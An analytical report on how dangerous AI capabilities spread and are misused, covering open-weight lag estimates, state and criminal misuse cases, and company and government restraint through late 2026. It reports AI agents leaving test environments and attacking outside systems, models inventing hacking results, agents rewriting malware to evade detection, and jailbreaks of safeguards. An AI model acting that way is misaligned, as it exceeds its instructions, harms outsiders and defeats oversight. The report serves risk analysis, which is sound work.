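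In October 2026 the best open-weight model on this scale was the Chinese GLM-5.3, which scored 160. That put it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so it was six to seven months behind the closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability with a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights on 4 November. Because the lag grows each day until someone publishes a better open model, measuring it on release day understates the usual lag.

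| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on ranges |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, though the studies used different tests and dates. Some studies may also understate the lag, because Epoch AI notes evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to published tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't tune for. AISI, in contrast, thinks it slightly underestimated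 open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

Even the longest of these lags is short by nuclear standards. Enrichment and reprocessing plants took about seven decades to reach 33 countries.

The lag also depends on what a few companies decide to publish. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, so without the Chinese models the gap would have been almost twice as long. But withholding a model would not stop the spread entirely, because the cost of building another one keeps falling.

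### Why falling costs widen access

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained this process in their 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips give developers more computing for each dollar, better algorithms need less computing for the same result, and the two gains multiply. For example, if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and training a model to a fixed standard takes a third as much computing as the year before, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.3 million in three years.

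As a given capability gets cheaper, more developers can afford it, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the "access effect". The richest developers can also spend as much as before and get a better model, which they call the "performance effect". The leaders can therefore keep a steady lead of a few months even as the models anyone can download improve rapidly, so the largest developers will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability.

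Someone who uses a published model pays to run it but not to train it, and running it is getting cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year. People can then run them at home, where no cloud company can notice.

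### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading is mostly the wrong strategy, because costs fall too quickly and stopping everyone would need very intrusive controls. But capabilities take time to spread beyond the leading models, which gives governments and companies what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". They can see from the leading models which capabilities will spread, and use the time to build defences.

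AISI treats the cyber lag in the same way, as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, its testers saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability so far, from GPT-5.5 and from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, an open-weight model, had matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 was probably at least as good at hacking as the Preview. If so, defenders had at most about seven months to prepare, from April until Kimi's weights came out in November.

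Seven months may be enough to fix a lot of software if defenders have access to the best models from the start. Time a developer spends testing a model in private adds to the total delay but doesn't help outsiders who don't know about it. And a fix protects only those who install it, as WannaCry showed.

Patches can also help attackers, because they reveal where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders who use the buffer to find and repair more flaws will therefore have to deliver the repairs faster.

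Biology is harder to prepare for. A company that sells synthetic DNA could start screening its orders within months, but developing a vaccine or improving ventilation in public buildings usually takes longer. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the length of any buffer in biology is uncertain. If AI mainly helps with digital work for now, physical obstacles may lengthen that buffer.

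### From uplift to attacks

Everyone in these trials was trying to complete the task, usually for pay. The results therefore can't show how many people would attempt an attack, and neither can the diffusion lag, which only dates the arrival of the means. The expected number of attacks in a year is roughly

*N* × *p*

where *N* is the number of people who try and *p* is each one's chance of success. An uplift study estimates how AI changes *p* on a substitute task. It sets *N* itself by recruiting volunteers.

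Not knowing *N*, the number of people who want to do harm, matters little while uplift is small. The discussion of small groups imagined two worlds, one with 1,000 unskilled would-be attackers and the other with a single skilled one. If AI multiplies each attacker's chance of success by 1.42, both worlds go from one expected attack in ten years to one in about seven. But the skilled attacker's chance can rise at most tenfold before success is certain, while each unskilled attacker's chance can rise 10,000-fold. So the better AI becomes at replacing skill, the more the number of attacks depends on *N*, which no uplift trial can measure.

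AI may also change *N*, because people are more likely to try something they think is easy, as al-Qaeda did with biological weapons after American warnings about them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those using it became less convinced that it did. People who overestimate AI could therefore decide to make an attempt even though the models can't yet help them much.

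## What people have done with the AI they have

The best evidence on how many people try to do harm with AI comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned, and from court cases and news stories that researchers have collected. None of this evidence has a control group, so anyone using it has to judge what each attacker would have done without AI, usually from what similar attackers did before they had it.

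### Hackers and weapons makers with state links

One of the most detailed recent cases is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. A group with at least one Russian-speaking member used Claude models in a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the case consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used AI to research targets, send deceptive emails, run commands inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until it went undetected.

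Midnight Blizzard broke into several American government departments in 2020, before such AI tools existed, so it would almost certainly have spied on Ukraine without them. AI seems to have let it work faster and against more targets. The automatic rewriting of its software may matter most, because defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise the software they used.

Google's reports describe a similar change. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, the group was describing a move towards using AI on an "industrial scale".

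The best-known case is one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers whom it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group told Claude they were doing legitimate security tests, then used it against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that Anthropic found AI had carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, and that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Even if the figure is right, it measures how the work was divided, not how much the AI added. A government could have paid people to take the same steps, though probably against fewer targets. Claude also sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

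OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives direct evidence of what happened without AI in at least one case. It describes a Chinese covert influence operation that apparently went ahead even though ChatGPT refused to help.

Anthropic describes six cases in which other users, in China, Russia and Yemen, worked on conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, with separate copies of the model acting as programmer, researcher and reviewer. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. A Chinese researcher with links to military institutes built software that ranked air defences by attack priority, and midway through the project changed the practice scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. In Russia, a freelance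 team was developing a swarm of explosive drones that could select human targets and detonate without a person's approval. The team had tested the swarm only in simulation, with some of the code loaded onto real circuit boards.

The people building these weapons already had the relevant expertise and hardware, so AI mainly replaced programmers. That probably mattered more in Yemen, where engineers who can write missile guidance software must be much scarcer than in China. Even there, AI did not remove the need for physical testing, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

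### Criminals seeking money

Anthropic's 2026 report also covers people the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same person collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

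ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale years before it had AI agents, and some of the thefts it has carried out with them would have happened anyway. But Anthropic believes that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, AI is removing a skill barrier to a crime that many people already want to commit, as rented software did for ransomware. Anthropic has some commercial interest in making its models look powerful, but it also has an interest in not making them look useful to thieves.

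In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had found using a "zero-day" exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the flaw first.

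Fraud needs less technical skill, so AI mostly replaces labour. In April 2026 a Chinese company was running more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude posing as a person. Over two weeks, about 4,700 of these fake profiles sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. Sending that many messages by hand would have taken about 175 workers, each writing one every 30 seconds for eight hours a day. Criminal compounds in South-East Asia already employed many more people than that, so romance fraud on this scale was possible before AI, but this company did not need a compound. It still hired some people for video calls, which Claude could not make.

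Earlier reports contain similar cases on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work more efficiently and with fewer errors. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards, and services that created false identities.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea, so a state was apparently stealing for money. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found the thieves had used a fake job interview, a tampered tool for software developers and one of Binance's own internal AI tools.

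Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees for "vibe coding" (letting AI write software from plain-language instructions). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the internal AI tool was the only new element and that every other step would have been possible without AI.

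Earlier thefts support Segal on most of the steps. In 2022 North Korean hackers stole about $600 million from the company behind the game Axie Infinity, reportedly after sending one of its engineers a fake job offer. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Neither theft is known to have depended on AI. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that after the Binance theft the company rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers, as a company would after any theft that began with its engineers' access.

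North Korea would therefore very likely have tried to rob Binance without AI, and it might have succeeded. We can't tell whether this attempt would have failed without it, because we don't know whether the thieves had another way past the point where they used the AI tool. The case is also hard to count as AI misuse, because the thieves used an AI system that Binance had installed for its own staff. An AI company looking for suspicious customers might have seen only Binance.

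### Lone attackers and armed groups

In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and said the suspect might have used AI to plan it. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which works with technology companies, also counts other mass violence, and lists more than 30 public cases worldwide, linked to more than 70 deaths. AI gave some practical help in the attacks that led to these deaths, but did not necessarily cause them.

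One of the deadliest cases was a car bombing in Delhi in November 2025, which killed eleven people. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an Indian charge sheet accuses a member of the cell of asking a commercial chatbot for engineering advice on explosive devices. Several members of the cell were medical professionals, educated enough to have found and understood much of this information elsewhere.

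Two American cases from 2025 involve people with less obvious resources. Prosecutors accused a Long Island man of building seven bombs with the help of AI and planning to set them off in Manhattan. He called the process "easier than buying gun powder", according to court documents quoted in the AI Incident Database. In Palm Springs, California, a man who thought human reproduction unethical bombed a fertility clinic in May and killed only himself. Prosecutors said he and an accomplice had plotted for more than a year and consulted a chatbot about explosives, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

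A month earlier, a gunman had killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. According to the news site The Slop, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on weapons, ammunition, and when and where to attack. The accused, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly used a family member's gun. He could have carried out a shooting without a chatbot, as many people have. If the advice made any difference, it probably affected the number of victims.

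Bomb-making instructions were in books and on the internet long before chatbots existed, so most of these attackers could probably have done something similar without AI. But the Long Island man's remark suggests that AI can make an attack seem easier, so some people who would have given up may now continue. A court record can't identify them, because it describes only what the accused did.

Organised groups have adopted AI too. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group in Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of Boko Haram's main factions used AI for help with weapons, planning, staying hidden and reviewing operations. The interviewees are a small sample of people who left, but their accounts are more believable because they include failures. The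 Decoder describes one in which a faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

Boko Haram killed tens of thousands of people before it had chatbots. Juelich thinks AI may so far have given such groups an advantage only in planning and troubleshooting (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

### Mass-casualty weapons

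As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone using AI to carry out a chemical, biological or nuclear attack that killed large numbers of people. There also seems to be no confirmed case of a terrorist or criminal getting close to having such a weapon with AI's help. The known AI-assisted attacks used bombs, guns and other ordinary weapons.

There is evidence of interest in mass-casualty weapons. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had considered them, though its use of AI remains conventional. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. CybersecAsia's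 *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate".

Many of those hundreds of people could have been curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards, rather than planning mass murder. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, for example, posed as ordinary users to test four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, and persuaded them to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). The test is good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show how often people want the help that the safeguards are meant to block.

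An attacker also needs more than accurate answers. Experts quoted by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, said that a working biological agent still requires specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated practice. Poisons such as ricin are easier, and people continue to obtain them without any reported help from AI. In October 2026 a federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). A lawsuit filed a month later does allege help from AI, but in a plot against one person. A man in North Carolina sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given his estranged wife detailed instructions for poisoning him (PowerTalk 1460, 2026, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*).

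The most capable users in the public record are professional scientists. Anthropic published five cases in which researchers, several of them in state-supported programmes, evaded its ban on users in their countries and used Claude for work on dangerous viruses or toxins. The work could have served either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. Claude's contribution ranged from clerical help to drafting, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. In one case, which involved bird flu, safeguards on stronger models had left the researcher with only weak ones, and Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited.

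These scientists had laboratories and training, so their research would probably have continued more slowly without AI. Anthropic is worried because it can't tell from such requests what the work is for. The researchers may not know either. Thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts and judged most to be ordinary civilian science.

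### How rare misuse is

More than a billion people now use AI, so Tech Against Terrorism's 30 or so cases come to about one for every 30 million users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Even if the "hundreds" of people asking about biological weapons and poisons numbered nearly a thousand, they were about one in 800,000 users.

Computer crime is more common. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If Claude had 50 million users in that year (an invented number), that would be one banned account for every 60,000 users. The number of people involved could be lower or higher than the number of accounts. Anthropic accuses operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models, while the account behind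 the grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers.

None of these figures is a conversion rate like those for states. Researchers know roughly which states could build a bomb and which did, but they are uncertain how many people could do serious harm with AI and how many have. Most users could not do serious harm with a chatbot, so counting them all makes misuse look rarer than it is among those who could.

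The number of known cases is probably much lower than the actual number. Companies can't see how people misuse open-weight models. Each company also sees only part of an operation that uses models from several companies, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that such operations were increasingly common. One platform that resold access to Claude automatically sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic could ban the Yemeni cell's accounts but could not take away the simulation software the cell had built, which worked offline.

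Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they don't show what most misuse looks like. OpenAI suspended the accounts in the Wall Street Journal's story but did not notify the authorities, and American law did not require it to. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes another case, in which a shooter had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack and OpenAI had not contacted local police, although its safety team recommended doing so. Both cases became public through journalism or after a tragedy, and there may be others that have not become public.

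Incident databases have the same weakness because they mostly collect what journalists have already reported, and an event listed in several databases is still only one piece of evidence. For example, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) covers the same ChatGPT queries that the Wall Street Journal uncovered.

Some attempts are missing from the record because safeguards stopped them. The number is hard to know because a refusal or a ban may only send a person elsewhere. When Anthropic shut down the reselling platform in May 2026, its operator was back within days. A casual user might instead give up, leaving only a blocked request as evidence. A low rate of misuse on hosted models may therefore be partly due to safeguards, and may not hold for models without them.

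At least one bias instead makes AI's contribution look larger than it is. People who plan attacks use chatbots for the same reasons as everybody else. If a third of adults use them, about a third of plotters would too, even if chatbots gave them no advantage over a search engine. The number of "AI-assisted" plots will therefore rise as more people use AI, whether or not AI causes any additional attacks.

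The absence of a mass-casualty attack is more reliable than the other figures, because such an attack would be hard to hide, even if investigators did not discover at once that AI had played a part. Failed and abandoned attempts are much easier to miss. The period is also short. OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had flagged internally as able to help people with limited education create biological hazards, in August 2025. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks of this kind happened at random, once a year on average. The chance of seeing none in the 16 months since then would be

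*e*^(−16/12) ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. The record so far is evidence against several such attacks a year, but it can't rule out one every year or two. Attackers would also need time to prepare, so plots that began with the newest models might not have come to light yet.

Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic attributes this at least partly to those models' safeguards. The cases therefore mostly show what people did with weaker models, and people may be able to do more with open-weight models as strong as Fable and Mythos.

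### Harm that nobody ordered

In all the cases above, a person decided to cause harm and used AI to do it. AI agents have also acted harmfully without anyone deciding they should. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems, as Reuters reported in December. The companies had given the agents tasks, but nobody had told them to attack outsiders.

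An AI agent may cause harm even when its owner wants none. Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent. They have been in accidents, and false alarms have brought governments closer to using them, but a warhead cannot choose a target or leave storage on its own. Explanations of nuclear restraint focus on what leaders want and fear, and assume that a weapon stays unused unless someone decides to use it. The number of harmful incidents involving AI agents will depend on how many agents people run, how much access they give them and how reliably the agents stay within their instructions, as well as on how many people have bad intentions.

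## How firms and governments have handled dangerous AI

The company that trains a leading AI model usually has access to its dangerous abilities first. It can keep the model to itself, share it with a few partners, sell access or publish the weights. Governments can interfere with that choice, and some are paying for their own models and data centres. The clearest case of a company holding back began in April 2026.

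### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and repairing them had become slower than finding them.

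Withholding a model counts as restraint only if the model is dangerous, and a company may benefit from seeming to have one too powerful to sell. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an early reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute did test it, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

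Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On the combined measure, the Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

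Epoch was less sure that the Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the danger was more than hype, and that wide access to such models would probably force everyone to patch software much faster. Anthropic therefore withheld something useful to attackers, though at least one competitor was not far behind.

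### Restraint or delay

On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model. More than 95% of sessions never triggered them. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as the Preview. While expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for such a release.

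Anthropic delayed the release of the model as a whole but never promised to withhold it permanently. Its April announcement said the eventual goal was to deploy models of this class "at scale". Its handling of the hacking ability looks more like restraint, because it sells most of what the model can do but limits access to the part that attackers would most want. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in September. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

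This restraint depends on the classifiers working every day, whereas a government that has never built a bomb has no comparable safeguard to maintain. The main danger is a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Before the launch, outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

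How long a firm can keep a capability scarce also depends on its competitors. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 148 days after Mythos 5 and matched it in the institute's hacking tests, so Anthropic could not have kept the ability scarce for long by itself. Anthropic had said in April that such capabilities would soon spread. The delay was therefore useful mainly because defenders made repairs in the meantime.

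### OpenAI slows down and pauses

OpenAI went through a similar sequence faster. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, it then had to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and said that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework affected when and how OpenAI released Astra but didn't stop the release, which had begun within about a week, as Fortune (2026) reported.

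OpenAI also briefly stopped adding to its own capability in September, when it paused training hours after disclosing on the 25th that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said that in one case they had reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the pause ended on 1 October. According to Condon, this was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

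The pauses are evidence that a leading developer will stop work that earns it money. But they came after accidents, the longer-term work resumed within weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to continue. OpenAI may also have had reason to act earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

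### Developers who publish their weights

Developers cannot recall model weights once they are published, so the decision to publish needs more care, and some developers have taken that care. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They judged that even this version fell short of the company's "high" risk rating and added little to what existing open models could already do.

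The second reason becomes easier to give with each release, because every new open model raises the level of capability already available. A developer that is slightly behind can also argue that holding back would achieve nothing. Each of these arguments may be correct, but together they lead developers to publish nearly everything.

Restraint among these developers is also fragile because if one company publishes a dangerous model, the others' restraint doesn't protect anyone from it. Suppose ten companies have a dangerous model and each has an 80% chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. By contrast, none of the ten states that built nuclear weapons gave its bombs to other states, so the other capable states still had to decide for themselves whether to build one.

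### Which rules bind

AI has no close equivalent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Developers are subject to their own promises, laws that mostly require disclosure, and emergency powers.

| Rule | Main demand on a developer | Penalty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Tests and safeguards that the company chose | Damage to its reputation, unless a law enforces the framework | Rewrite it |
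| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Revise the framework and publish the reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | None while the company remains covered |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales | Leave the EU market |
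| US export controls | Whatever an order specifies | Civil and criminal penalties | Persuade the government to lift the order |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | None in law | Stop complying |

SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, at least until the company changes them. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet that law. Its separate Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires in places. SB 53's fines are small compared with the revenue from a leading model. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers, so a small company or a university could publish a dangerous model without meeting the law's main duties.

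The European Union has stronger powers. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. It has yet to show how it will use these powers. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

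So far, US export control is the power that has taken a leading model off the market. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

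The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the controls lifted. If the results are right, the order removed a well-guarded model while people could still download a less guarded one that could do the same task.

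The US directive to suspend access to Fable 5 shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, much faster than any government stopped an ally's nuclear programme. It also shows that such a power can work badly without agreed rules. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, but supports a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

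No such power followed. Instead, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and Basu says it formalises self-regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and promised to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards to follow by the end of January 2027.

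The accord is easier to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members must give three months' notice and state their reasons. The companies also hire their own auditors, whereas nuclear inspectors work for an international agency. The accord may still matter if customers, insurers or courts come to treat its standards as the minimum for a careful company.

International rules are weaker still. The G20 countries, including China and Russia, have endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation and advise against creating new regulatory agencies. A United Nations framework convention on AI safety is only a proposal, made by Singapore.

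### What a firm loses by waiting

A simple comparison shows why voluntary restraint is harder for a company than for a latent state. Suppose a company cares only about its own profit. It will delay a release to improve its safeguards if

*m* × *R* < *s* × Δ*p* × *L*

where *m* is the number of months it waits and *R* is the profit it loses each month. On the other side, *L* is the cost of a disaster, Δ*p* is how much the delay lowers the chance of one, and *s* is the share of the cost that falls on the company.

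In a hypothetical example, delaying a model's release by two months costs a company $2 billion a month, or $4 billion in total. The delay makes a $200 billion disaster 5 percentage points less likely, which reduces expected harm by $10 billion. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the disaster's cost, waiting saves it just $2 billion in expected losses, so it releases the model early.

A government considering a nuclear bomb has almost the opposite incentives from an AI company. The bomb earns no revenue, and the government's own country suffers most of the harm from sanctions or an attack on its plants. The government also loses little by waiting, because its enrichment plant will still be there in ten years, while a company may lose its advantage in a few months when a competitor sells something better.

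These incentives don't determine what a company will do. Anthropic made some sacrifices to release Fable 5 more safely. It blocked many harmless requests, doubled the staff working on its cyber safeguards before launch, and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic has strong motives both to be careful and to continue if it believes its leaked prospectus, which described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

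The companies know they have a collective problem. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for measures that "shift incentives" so that developers can pace their work. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so even one that sincerely wants to slow down has reason to ask for this. A company also gives up little by asking while no government agrees. Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China, although 55% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month said slowing AI development would be good.

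### Are states hedging with AI?

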